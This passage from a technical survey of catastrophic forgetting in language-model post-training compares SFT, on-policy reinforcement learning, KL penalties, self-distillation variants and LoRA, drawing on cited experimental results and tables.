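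*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) used bell curves to simulate forgetting under forward KL, which corresponds to SFT, and reverse KL, which corresponds to reinforcement learning. Which one forgot less depended on whether the model had one peak or two. The target had an old peak holding three quarters of the probability and a new peak holding the rest. A model with a single peak forgot less under forward KL, as one might expect, since forward KL covers every peak. By the time it had learned the new peak, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one, compared with 0.70 under reverse KL. A model that started with two peaks, one already near the old target, forgot less under reverse KL. Forward KL moved probability away from the old peak and lost 0.12 of the overlap, while reverse KL moved the second peak to the new target and left the first largely intact. Reverse KL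 also began to forget when the new target was further away.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove a version of this in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*. If the model puts weight w on the old peak and the peaks don't overlap, SFT on new data alone has a loss of ln(1/(1 − w)) plus a term that doesn't depend on w. The loss is therefore lowest at w = 0, however well the model represents the old behaviour. In their analysis, reverse KL keeps the old peak only because its target includes the old behaviour. Replay adds the old behaviour to SFT's target too, so if a tenth of the training data is old, the best w is a tenth.

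These bell-curve models represent old and new behaviour as competing answers to one prompt. A language model can usually distinguish a chemistry question from a request for code, so learning to answer one needn't make its earlier answers to the other less probable. The interference comes through shared weights, which the bell-curve models leave out.

### Why on-policy training ends nearer the original

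On-policy training uses text sampled from the model as it currently is. In the earlier example, the original model gives answers A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Suppose that B and D are both correct. Reinforcement learning without a penalty pushes each logit, on average, in proportion to

qᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward, here 0.35. The first step raises B in proportion to 0.195 and D in proportion to 0.033. SFT on example answers that always say D would raise D in proportion to 0.95. The factor qᵢ is what makes on-policy training conservative, since the model rarely samples an unlikely answer and so rarely learns from it.

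| Final distribution, all perfectly accurate | A | B | C | D | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original restricted to correct answers | 0 | 0.857 | 0 | 0.143 | 1.05 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Always D (SFT on examples) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a 0-or-1 reward converges to the distribution in the first row, which has the smallest reverse KL from the original of any accurate distribution. The proof treats training as alternating between keeping only the correct samples and fitting the model to them. It assumes that the fitting errors shrink quickly and that the distributions the model can represent meet a condition that neural networks don't in general satisfy. Ordinary gradient steps favour whichever correct answer is already more likely, so in practice the model may drift towards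 the distribution in the second row, which is still much closer to the original than the third.

To test whether on-policy sampling is the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on chemistry. GRPO and a version that learns only from correct answers are on-policy, meaning they train on the model's own samples. SFT and SimPO use fixed data, and SimPO also learns from wrong answers. The on-policy methods caused less forgetting and a smaller KL shift from the original model, while learning from wrong answers made little difference.

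Chen and colleagues found the same on three other tasks. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general-knowledge questions, SFT raised its score on that task by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tests by an average of 38.5 points. GRPO raised the task score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tests. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions.

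SFT data can be close to a model's original outputs. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the example answers came from Qwen3-32B, and training on them caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model. On one test of hard science questions, the Qwen3 model trained on these answers beat the models trained by reinforcement learning.

### Later tests of the relation

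*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports the general trend, as scores for safety and helpfulness both fell as the KL divergence per token from the model before fine-tuning grew. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), a paper on the limits of on-policy self-distillation, explicitly assumes this relation, so it adds no evidence.

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting. They estimated each KL from 100 examples. The table shows half of their results, with the KL first and then the average drop, in points, on other tests.

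| Model and target task | SFT on the model's own correct answers | SFT on a 70B model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic puzzles | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |

GRPO has the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every row. But in all three rows, the SFT run with the larger KL forgot slightly less than the other. KL values also aren't comparable across tasks, so a limit taken from one task could be useless on another. One model lost 14 points at a KL of 3, while another lost nothing at a KL of 71.

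The severe forgetting in the second column is also surprising because the model was trained on correct samples from the original model, which are exactly the ideal labels of the parity experiment. The model probably memorised the particular answers it saw, as discussed earlier for repeated samples, and so ended far from the distribution that produced them. Sampling new answers from the current model at the start of each epoch removed most of the forgetting.

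Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, found even less support for a relation between KL and forgetting. They used several methods to teach two models (seven and eight billion parameters) new facts from documents, then correlated KL on those documents with forgetting. For invented news, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.54. For biomedical texts, three of the four were negative, between −0.40 and −0.55. Each correlation rests on only six fine-tuned models, so it would have to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be unlikely by chance. These results therefore neither confirm nor refute the relation.

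In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT and then continued with reinforcement learning. The final model had a larger KL from the original than the SFT model did, but it retained more of its earlier abilities. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads in the circuit that the researchers had identified in the original, compared with 52% after SFT. They measured KL on the old tasks, where it should best predict retention. But they tested only one small model on one target task, and reinforcement learning may have restored abilities that SFT had only hidden.

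### Damage that the measurement misses

On the old tasks' own text, the link between KL and forgetting is partly a matter of definition. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that for a task the model had learned fully, the rise in cross-entropy equals the average KL(p‖q) on that task's inputs. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the loss of reward on an old task in a similar way. For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most

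√(KL/2)

where KL is the divergence over whole answers to the old task's prompts. The guarantee is weak in practice. A divergence of only 0.001 per token adds up to 0.5 over 500 tokens, and the bound then allows accuracy to fall by 50 points.

Keeping KL low on the target task's text doesn't guarantee that the model's outputs stay close to the original on other text. Shenfeld and colleagues have some evidence that changes on the target task and changes elsewhere occur together in ordinary training. In the parity experiment, the steps that changed the digit outputs most also tended to be in directions that increase the loss on clothing. But they don't know why, and nobody has shown that this holds for every kind of data.

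A single KL value also can't show which abilities are at risk. After Padmanabhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the invented news, its score fell from 49.9% to 24.5% in mathematics, but only from 53.7% to 52.3% on a broad reasoning test. The largest losses were in skills the model had gained between pretraining and its release as an assistant. In three of the four models, the correlation between a skill's earlier gain and its later loss was at least 0.83. An engineer could use this correlation to choose which text to protect.

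Averaging KL over tokens can hide a decisive change, as averaging does in perplexity. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a one-token answer at the end of a 500-token solution from 0.01 to 0.99, the average reverse KL over the solution is only 0.009. Most of the fine-tuning runs in *Robust Policy Optimization* stayed within 0.3 per token, a limit more than thirty times as high.

Training can even favour such changes. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. With a KL penalty on every token, the model can earn this reward with the least penalty by leaving its reasoning unchanged and changing only the short final answer. A large change on a rare prompt incurs a similarly small penalty, since it barely affects the average divergence.

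### What happens when a penalty enforces low KL

A high learning rate or a long run increases both KL and forgetting, so the two would correlate even if neither caused the other. The language-model runs in *RL's Razor* had no KL penalty, so the curve fitted to them can't show what adding one would do. The experiment with ideal labels is better evidence, because the researchers chose the labels for their low KL, and forgetting fell. But that experiment used a small image network, and choosing labels is different from adding a second loss that conflicts with them.

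Direct tests of a penalty have had mixed results. In the experiments by Riemer and colleagues, raising only the penalty's weight removed most of the forgetting, which is hard to explain unless the penalty caused the improvement. Padmanabhan and colleagues applied a penalty with a weight of 0.1 on the new documents. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it prevented nearly all of the loss in mathematics after training on the news, but reduced the gain in new knowledge by two-fifths. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it did not prevent the loss in instruction following, which fell from 85.3% to 68.1% without the penalty and to 64.9% with it. They tried only one weight and chose learning rates for the best score on the new facts, which is likely to cause forgetting with any method.

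A KL penalty can thus help a model retain old abilities, but its effect depends on the text used to compute it, its weight and the task. A low KL at the end of training is even weaker evidence of retention, especially when the training loss includes KL, because the optimiser may then lower it in ways that don't preserve old abilities.

### KL penalties in current reinforcement learning

Developers have been dropping the penalty for moving away from the original model. According to Lambert, GLM-5 omits it to speed up learning, and the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version left it out. The penalty is less necessary now because rewards from automatic checks are harder to exploit than the learned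 reward models of InstructGPT's time. Developers now worry more about differences between the model being trained and the slightly older copy that generates its answers, so they limit those instead.

Without the penalty, the objective does not refer to the original model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this leaves room for catastrophic forgetting. On-policy sampling is then the only protection. Some developers use a small penalty at the start for a different reason, to keep the model trying varied answers. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), a model learning to write database queries without a penalty lost most of the variety in its outputs within 40 steps and stopped improving. A penalty of 0.005, reduced to 0.001 at step 40 and to zero at step 80, prevented this.

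Reverse KL does not reliably prevent a loss of variety, because it can stay low when a model stops producing some of the reference model's likely outputs. In *ARMOR* (2026), even a reverse KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 only delayed instability. The model settled on a few kinds of solution that were already plausible under the reference model, and forward KL rose sharply while the reverse KL penalty stayed low.

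Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, show that on-policy training can also make a model forget parts of the task it is learning. They followed individual test problems while training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics. With each problem scored at its best checkpoint, the model gained 28.2 points, but it had lost 17.5 of them by the end of training. Replaying its earlier correct solutions reduced the loss to 4.5 points and raised final accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%. A KL penalty towards the original model helped less than replay in mathematics. In programming, it preserved most of the range of solvable problems, but the original model could already solve nearly all of those given 64 attempts. Such a penalty can preserve only what the original model could already do, which excludes solutions discovered during training.

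## Using the same model to teach a new task or restore a lost ability

In the methods described so far, the soft targets reflect only the model's old behaviour, and the new task comes from labels that often conflict with them. Several methods from 2026 combine both in one target. The teacher is the same model with the correct answer, or a relevant document, in its prompt. The student gets only the question and learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. This relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights.

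The teacher and student start with the same weights, so at first their predictions differ only where the extra text matters. At most tokens it matters little, so the target is close to what the student already predicts. Most of the learning happens at the token that names the right chemical, where the teacher is far more confident than the student.

### Training on the student's own answers

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, call their method self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a name that Yang and colleagues had already given to training on rewritten answers. Two of the researchers also wrote *RL's Razor*, and they wanted the retention of on-policy training without needing a reward. Each training step has four parts:

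1. The student receives a question x and writes one answer.
2. The teacher's prompt contains the question, a reference answer c presented as an example, and a request for an answer of its own with the reasoning included.
3. Both models compute their next-token probabilities at every token of the student's answer. The loss is the divergence between the two, and only the student's weights follow its gradient.
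4. The teacher's weights move 1–5% of the way towards the student's.

The paper derives the loss with reverse KL, which makes the method a form of reinforcement learning. The best distribution under a KL penalty, π*, is the original p tilted towards high rewards, so the reward equals β · ln(π*(y)/p(y)) plus a constant. Nobody knows π* when there are only example answers, but if the prompted model is a good approximation to it, the reward becomes

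r(y) = ln p(y | x, c) − ln p(y | x)

up to scale. An answer earns a reward if the reference answer in the prompt makes it more likely. If its probability rises from 0.02 to 0.30, the reward is 2.7, and if it falls from 0.10 to 0.01, the reward is −2.3.

In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results with forward KL, and the gradients suggest why. In the earlier example of a new chief executive, the student gives the old name a probability of 0.97, the new one 0.001 and a third 0.029. If the teacher, with the new name in its prompt, gives them 0.08, 0.90 and 0.02, the initial gradient on the new name's logit has a magnitude of 0.899 with forward KL but only 0.009 with reverse KL, because the reverse KL gradient is proportional to the student's own probability for the token.

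The averaged teacher is a compromise between a frozen copy of the original model and the current student. Using the frozen copy as the teacher gave stable training but worse results, because it did not reflect what the student had learned. Using the current student let small random changes compound until training became unstable. But an averaged teacher soon drifts away from the original model, so retention depends on each target being close to what the student already predicts.

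To check whether the prompted model is a good teacher, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a set of tool-use problems. It solved 42% without the reference answers and 100% with them. A perfect score is unsurprising when the prompt contains the answer, but the researchers also read 50 of the solutions and found valid reasoning in all of them. The prompted model's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model after SFT on the same answers.

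### The comparison with SFT

Shenfeld and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model separately on each of three tasks. Each cell gives the score on the new task, then the average score on six older benchmarks.

| Method | Science questions | Tool use | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| DFT | 54.8 / 60.2 | 64.2 / 60.8 | 36.2 / 64.0 |
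| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

SDFT learned the most on every task, and its average score on the older benchmarks fell by at most one point. The instruction-following score fell further after training on science, from 74.3% to 66.8% with SDFT and to 35.3% with SFT.

The researchers chose each method's settings by its score on the new task. This probably made SFT forget more than it needed to, as in the tool-use runs by Joshi and colleagues. The lead on the new task is harder to dismiss, although the tool-use test has only 97 questions, so seven points there is about seven questions.

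When one model learned the three tasks in turn, SDFT kept each earlier skill, while SFT lost it as soon as the next task began. To test whether SDFT could also teach new facts, the researchers generated questions from Wikipedia articles on natural disasters of 2025, which the model could not have known about. SFT on the questions reached 80% accuracy and SDFT reached 89%, close to the 91% that the original model scored with the right article in its prompt. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SFT scored 80% and SDFT scored 98%.

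A prompted teacher can also preserve a behavior that the reference answers lack. Olmo-3-7B-Think reasons at length before it answers, but the medical reference answers contained no reasoning. SFT on them shortened its responses from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With SDFT, responses were still about 4,200 tokens long and accuracy rose to 43.7%.

### What the method needs from the model

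A model is a poor teacher if it can't use the answer in its prompt. On the science questions, SDFT scored lower than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but four points higher with the 7-billion model and seven points higher with the 14-billion model. Shenfeld and colleagues also found it hard to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step. The student also picks up phrases that make sense only with the teacher's prompt, such as "Based on the text...". Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed these phrases by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss.

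SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long, mainly because it has to sample answers. It still takes less computation than GRPO because it needs only one answer per question.

Zhu and colleagues found a more serious weakness when they taught models 400 recent news items. SDFT never got above 10.3% on reworded questions, while SFT reached 35–48%. A student with no information about an event mostly writes wrong answers, and the teacher then has to predict how a wrong answer should continue. SDFT did much better on natural disasters, but that test was quite different. The teacher's prompt contained the whole article as well as the answer, and the training set had many questions about each article. Removing the answer from the teacher's prompt lowered accuracy on the disaster questions from 89% to 75%. Most of the models in the news test were also smaller.

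### Scoring the reference answer instead

Zhu and colleagues propose gold-conditioned distillation (GCD), which removes the sampling. The teacher's prompt contains the reference answer and an instruction to repeat it. The teacher and student then compute probabilities along the reference answer, as in SFT, and the student minimises the forward KL from the teacher. The student therefore never trains on a wrong answer, though this also means it cannot learn from its own mistakes.

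In the next table, each cell gives the new-task score, then the average of five older benchmarks.

| Model and new task | Before | SFT | SDFT | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, tool use | 34.0 / 64.4 | 60.8 / 59.7 | 55.7 / 61.7 | 66.3 / 59.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, tool use | 36.1 / 62.0 | 62.9 / 57.0 | 60.8 / 60.4 | 71.1 / 57.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tool use | 52.6 / 66.0 | 66.0 / 64.0 | 35.1 / 66.0 | 67.0 / 64.8 |
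| Qwen2.5-3B, news | 1.5 / 64.4 | 36.8 / 57.4 | 10.3 / 59.7 | 38.0 / 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, news | 0.3 / 66.0 | 48.3 / 60.5 | 5.8 / 65.1 | 45.8 / 61.9 |

GCD usually learned more than SFT, but it prevented little of the forgetting. SDFT forgot less in all five rows, though in the news rows this was mainly because it learned so little. On Llama, its tool-use score ended well below where the model started, which suggests that some setting in that run was wrong for the method. The paper reports a search over SDFT's learning rate only for the news rows.

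Measurements on individual tokens help to explain why GCD's retention is so close to SFT's. The researchers looked at positions in the tool-use answers where even the prompted teacher was uncertain about the reference token, often because a synonym would also fit, such as "mass" for "weight". At these positions, the original model gave the reference token an average probability of 0.10, and the teacher gave it 0.55. Training raised the original model's figure to 0.94 with SFT and 0.86 with GCD. The combined probability of the original model's five most likely tokens fell from 0.88 to 0.05 after SFT and 0.10 after GCD, so even GCD preserved very little of the original distribution. One reason is that the averaged teacher follows the student, so the target becomes sharper during training.

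The paper also tested the direction of the KL divergence. With reverse KL, the small Qwen model's accuracy on news fell from 38.0% to 11.0%, as expected from the weak gradient on unlikely tokens. On tool use, where the model already had some ability, accuracy fell only from 66.3% to 55.7%.

Adding a KL penalty towards the original model did not help SFT teach the news. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the model learned about as much as with SFT alone, and from 0.3 upwards it learned much less. The penalty pulls the model back towards predictions made without the new fact, whereas a prompted teacher's predictions already contain it. Zhu and colleagues don't report how much the penalised models forgot, so their test shows only how the penalty affected learning.

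### Mixing prompted and unprompted tokens

*MIXSD* uses the original model to generate new training answers before fine-tuning, one token at a time. Each token is sampled with the reference answer in the prompt with probability 1 − m, and without it with probability m. In both cases, the model continues the same partly written answer. The student then trains on the finished text with the ordinary SFT loss, so the sampling is done only once.

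On average, the target at each token is

(1 − m) · p(·| x, c) + m · p(·| x)

If the prompted model gives the new fact a probability of 0.9 at some token and the unprompted model gives it 0.001, the fact appears with probability 0.63 when m is 0.3 and 0.27 when m is 0.7. A high m protects old behaviour by putting errors into the training text.

The researchers tested this on invented facts about people, places and organisations. Each cell shows recall of those facts, then the average score on five general benchmarks. The on-policy row shows a method that closely resembles SDFT and samples eight answers per question.

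| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 / 56.5 | 0 / 82.6 | 0 / 72.2 |
| SFT | 99 / 14.3 | 100 / 43.2 | 100 / 46.1 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 99 / 5.1 | 100 / 60.6 | 99 / 61.8 |
| MixSD, m = 0 | 96 / 8.6 | 99 / 76.4 | 100 / 66.7 |
| MixSD, m = 0.3 | 100 / 39.9 | 94 / 74.3 | 99 / 70.0 |
| MixSD, m = 0.5 | 97 / 40.3 | 89 / 77.5 | 97 / 72.4 |
| MixSD, m = 0.7 | 71 / 36.1 | 85 / 79.9 | 73 / 70.8 |

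When m is zero, there is no mixing, and the method is close to the rewriting that Yang and colleagues used. On the two larger models, rewriting alone prevented most of the forgetting, and mixing added a few points. On the smallest model, rewriting did not help, but mixing made a large difference.

In the reference answers, 27–42% of the tokens had a probability below about 0.03% under the original model, compared with 4–8% in the training text made with m at 0.3. The two methods also led to different kinds of errors. After SFT on a larger set of invented facts, about half of the smallest model's wrong answers to general-knowledge questions named invented people or places, and nearly all the rest were short template answers with no reasoning. After MixSD, at least 71% of its wrong answers were coherent attempts.

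MixSD's advantage over on-policy self-distillation depends on the task. When learning invented arithmetic operations, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 90.9% with on-policy self-distillation and 89.1% with MixSD, and it kept almost the same general ability with both (77.7 and 79.2). The smallest model learned more with on-policy self-distillation, without forgetting more than it did with MixSD.

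MixSD also worked when new facts had to replace old ones, which is the hardest case for an ordinary anchor. With m at 0.3, it matched SFT's accuracy on the changed facts, and the two larger models kept more than 90% of their general ability. MEMIT, which writes facts directly into selected weights, barely reduced general ability but reached only 53–70% accuracy on the changed facts.

### Learning from documents without questions

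A company that wants a model to learn its internal documents may have no questions and answers to train on. Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore use each document as its own prompt, a method they call distillation via split contexts. They pick five sentences from a document. The frozen original model predicts each sentence with all the preceding text in its prompt, and the student predicts the same sentence with none of it. Training minimises the forward KL between the two sets of predictions. With a suitable attention mask, each model processes all five sentences in one forward pass, so neither has to generate text.

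Suppose a document reports that Ana Ruiz now runs the company Norvex, and later says "Norvex said that Ruiz would move its head office." After "Norvex said that", the teacher gives "Ruiz" a much higher probability than the student does. By matching the teacher's probability, the student learns to connect the two names. The loss doesn't help the student learn a detail that the earlier text doesn't make easier to predict, such as a date that appears only once.

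The experiments with invented news also included several common methods of guarding against forgetting. Each cell below gives accuracy on the news, followed by the average score on the three tests whose scores fell most, which cover instruction following, mathematics and programming.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 15.5 / 69.7 | 20.1 / 58.8 | 26.4 / 60.3 | 16.3 / 83.1 |
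| Fine-tuning | 40.9 / 53.3 | 35.1 / 48.1 | 44.6 / 48.1 | 35.4 / 73.9 |
| With a KL penalty | 40.1 / 57.5 | 33.7 / 47.3 | 37.4 / 58.6 | 30.8 / 76.0 |
| With LoRA | 35.6 / 66.0 | 31.0 / 55.7 | 45.0 / 58.1 | 29.9 / 85.1 |
| On the model's own rewording | 42.9 / 54.5 | 37.4 / 45.0 | 38.1 / 50.9 | 32.2 / 63.7 |
| Fine-tuning, gentler learning rate | 36.3 / 67.9 | 33.9 / 57.6 | 38.5 / 59.1 | 32.6 / 82.0 |
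| Split contexts | 44.2 / 66.1 | 44.9 / 54.7 | 42.3 / 59.7 | 37.4 / 81.1 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that none of the usual guards reliably stops forgetting without reducing learning. That is fair, but some guards worked better than others. LoRA prevented at least 70% of the loss on every model, though three of the four models learned less with it than with full fine-tuning. The KL penalty prevented most of the loss on one model, a quarter of it on two others and none on Llama. Rewording the documents, which had helped in Yang and colleagues' work, made forgetting worse on two models. Padmanabhan and colleagues did not test a penalty on changes to the weights.

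The learning rate in the upper rows also favoured learning over retention. For the last two rows, the researchers searched over ten learning rates and allowed a loss of about five points on each of the three tests. With that search, plain fine-tuning did about as well as LoRA overall and better than the KL penalty on most models. The fair comparison for split contexts is therefore with this gentler fine-tuning. Models trained with split contexts still learned 4 to 11 points more, though three of them also forgot slightly more. On biomedical abstracts, split contexts again led to the most learning, but on two models the lead over the next best method was only about one point, or two questions in a test of 209.

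This setting differs from those where a KL penalty worked well. Riemer and colleagues taught models to simplify texts and write headlines, which takes little new knowledge, so the labels and the anchor rarely disagreed by much. When news contradicts a model's existing knowledge, the two conflict at the tokens that state the new facts. In the Verilog experiment, the penalty covered general text, while here it covered only the news articles, which are nothing like conversations with a chat assistant.

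Split contexts has the same gap in its text but still caused less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning at the same learning rate. At the highest rate tested on Qwen2.5-7B, the instruction-following score fell by 8.4 points with split contexts, compared with 14.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. This is probably because its targets never require a token that is implausible under the original model, given the context.

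### A proof that depends on where tasks conflict

In *Learning without Overwriting*, Uemura and Suzuki (2026) prove that a model can learn a series of tasks through self-distillation without forgetting earlier ones, whereas SFT causes forgetting. They represent reasoning as a walk through a network of states. Most steps, such as rearranging an equation, are easy and connect similar states. A few hard steps lead to a different group of states, and the model solves a task by reaching the right group.

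SFT trains on every step of a correct path. In self-distillation, the teacher has a hint that lists only the hard steps, so the student's weights change only at the states where those steps begin. Under the paper's assumptions, training on later tasks never makes a correct hard step from an earlier task less likely, and may make it more likely if the tasks share that step. The guaranteed success rate on the earlier task stays the same however many tasks follow.

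For SFT, let θ be the share of correct paths for the old task that conflict with the new one. As training continues, the old task's success rate can't stay above

(probability of the most likely 1 − θ of the old paths) + (a term that shrinks to zero)

If the model used ten correct paths equally often and six of them conflict, it keeps at most 40% of its old success in the long run.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that related tasks conflict only in their easy steps, which self-distillation never trains on. It also gives each step its own weights, so a change at one state has no effect on another, unlike in a real network. The model must already take the easy steps well and have some small chance of taking each hard one. Because self-distillation doesn't train on the easy steps, it also leaves the model's existing errors there, while SFT can correct them. The theorem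 describes one way in which sparse training signals could protect old skills, but it doesn't show that a language model trained with SDFT won't forget. In a small test, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on algebra and then on probability. The model kept its algebra skills with self-distillation but not with SFT. However, the researchers built the hints to change the teacher's predictions at only one mistaken step, which is much narrower than giving the teacher a whole reference answer.

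### Repairing a model after it has forgotten

An engineer who still has an earlier checkpoint can also restore lost abilities after fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a repair step from the AI company Thinking Machines. After SFT, the model answers general prompts and trains on its own answers to match the original model's probabilities. This also distills from the anchor, but in a separate stage and on text unrelated to the new task.

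The repair recovered 56% of the average loss after science training, 81% after tool use and 45% after medical training. It changed the new-task scores by at most 0.2 points, so the network had room for both the new skill and the old ones. The repaired model was still a little worse than SDFT's on both the new tasks and the old abilities. After science training, the repair raised instruction following only from 35.3% to 52.9%, compared with 74.3% originally.

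Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs*, studied recovery in more detail. They taught models several tasks in turn, then used SDFT to restore performance on the first, with the checkpoint from before the loss as the teacher. The table gives Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on that first task. The first column averages three runs with different random seeds.

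| Method | Science, after one more task | Science, after three more tasks | Tool use, after three more tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 60.8 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| After the loss | 56.0 | 59.8 | 70.1 |
| SDFT | 62.5 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| Standard forward-KL distillation | 60.6 | 75.9 | 70.1 |
| Further SFT | 62.9 | 71.8 | 56.7 |
| Replay of old data | 66.2 | 72.8 | 70.1 |

SDFT restored the lost task each time, but so did simpler methods in most cases. In the first column, SFT did just as well and replay did better. SDFT was more dependable than SFT, however. In the third column, where there was hardly anything to repair, SFT lowered the model's tool-use score by 13 points and its programming score from 58.7% to zero, because the model stopped writing code in the required format. Neither SDFT nor ordinary distillation did such damage, so the protection seems to come from soft targets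 in general rather than from the student's own samples.

Some of these gains are new learning rather than recovery, since the repaired model often scored higher than it had before the loss. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, science accuracy fell from 60.0% to 37.9% after tool-use training. With the original model as the teacher, science accuracy rose to 61.5%, although that model had never had the science training. With the science-trained checkpoint as the teacher, it rose to 65.5%, but tool use fell from 65.0% to 57.7%. That checkpoint had scored only 19.6% on tool use, so training the student to match it probably made the student worse at tool use too.

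A repair may also be unnecessary. In the longer sequence, programming accuracy fell from 67.3% to 9.3% after tool-use training, then rose back to 61.3% after the next stage, which taught only mathematics. Liu and colleagues traced the drop to the format of the answers but did not investigate the recovery.

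## LoRA as a way to limit forgetting

Prompted teachers and repair steps change a model's training targets but still allow any weight to change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts how the weights can change. Most engineers choose it to save memory, and many also expect it to reduce forgetting. The experiments by Padmanabhan and colleagues gave some reason to doubt that expectation, because full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, did about as well as LoRA with a lower learning rate.

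### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. Each matrix W multiplies a vector x, a list of numbers that represents the text at some stage of processing, and gives the output Wx. LoRA freezes W and trains a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank, r, is small, usually between 8 and 64, and α is a fixed scaling factor. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the correction is zero at first and the model behaves exactly like the original. Training changes only A and B. Afterwards, the engineer can add the correction to W permanently, or keep it as a separate "adapter" and switch it off to get the original model back.

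A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 each, or 131,072 in total, which is less than 1% of the matrix.

### Why a small correction can change every output

LoRA saves memory because it trains fewer weights. With the common Adam optimiser, full fine-tuning stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight. At four bytes each, these take up 84 GB for a model with seven billion weights. LoRA stores them only for A and B. It also needs less arithmetic. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 Thinking Machines Lab article on when LoRA matches full fine-tuning, counts 3N² multiplications per token to train an N × N matrix in full and 2N² + 6Nr with LoRA. For the matrix above, LoRA needs 67% as many multiplications.

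A model fine-tuned with LoRA can still lose old abilities. For an input x, LoRA adds (α/r)B(Ax) to a layer's output, which is zero only if x is orthogonal to every row of A. At rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so the output shifts by α(a·x)b. Suppose that a is (1, 0, 0), and that the model represents a chemistry question as (1, 3, 0) and a request for a poem as (1, 0, −2). Then a·x is 1 for both, so a correction learned from chemistry changes the output for the poem by just as much. A low rank doesn't limit the size of the shift either, because training can make the entries of b arbitrarily large.

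LoRA may still offer some protection. If the 16 rows of A pointed in random directions, an unrelated vector of 4,096 numbers would have only about a sixteenth of its length in the space they span, compared with a quarter at rank 256. But training adjusts A, and the vectors for different texts tend to have large components in common, so the real overlap is probably greater.

Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) analysed a simplified attention network with a low-rank correction in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*. Their results suggest that forgetting goes fairly sharply from slight to severe as the correction grows, and also as the network gets deeper.

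### Learning less and forgetting less

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiments on this question in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and on mathematics, using continued pretraining in some runs and SFT in others. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. SFT used questions with answers, with 73 million tokens for programming and 103 million for mathematics. They applied LoRA to all layers at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and searched over learning rates for each method.

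Each cell in the table shows accuracy on the target task (writing short programs or solving school mathematics problems), followed by the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, 20 billion tokens | 26.3 / 54.5 | 22.4 / 61.7 | 19.6 / 62.6 | 16.2 / 63.5 |
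| Mathematical web pages, 20 billion tokens | 29.3 / 61.8 | 20.2 / 61.6 | 16.3 / 62.7 | 15.8 / 63.7 |
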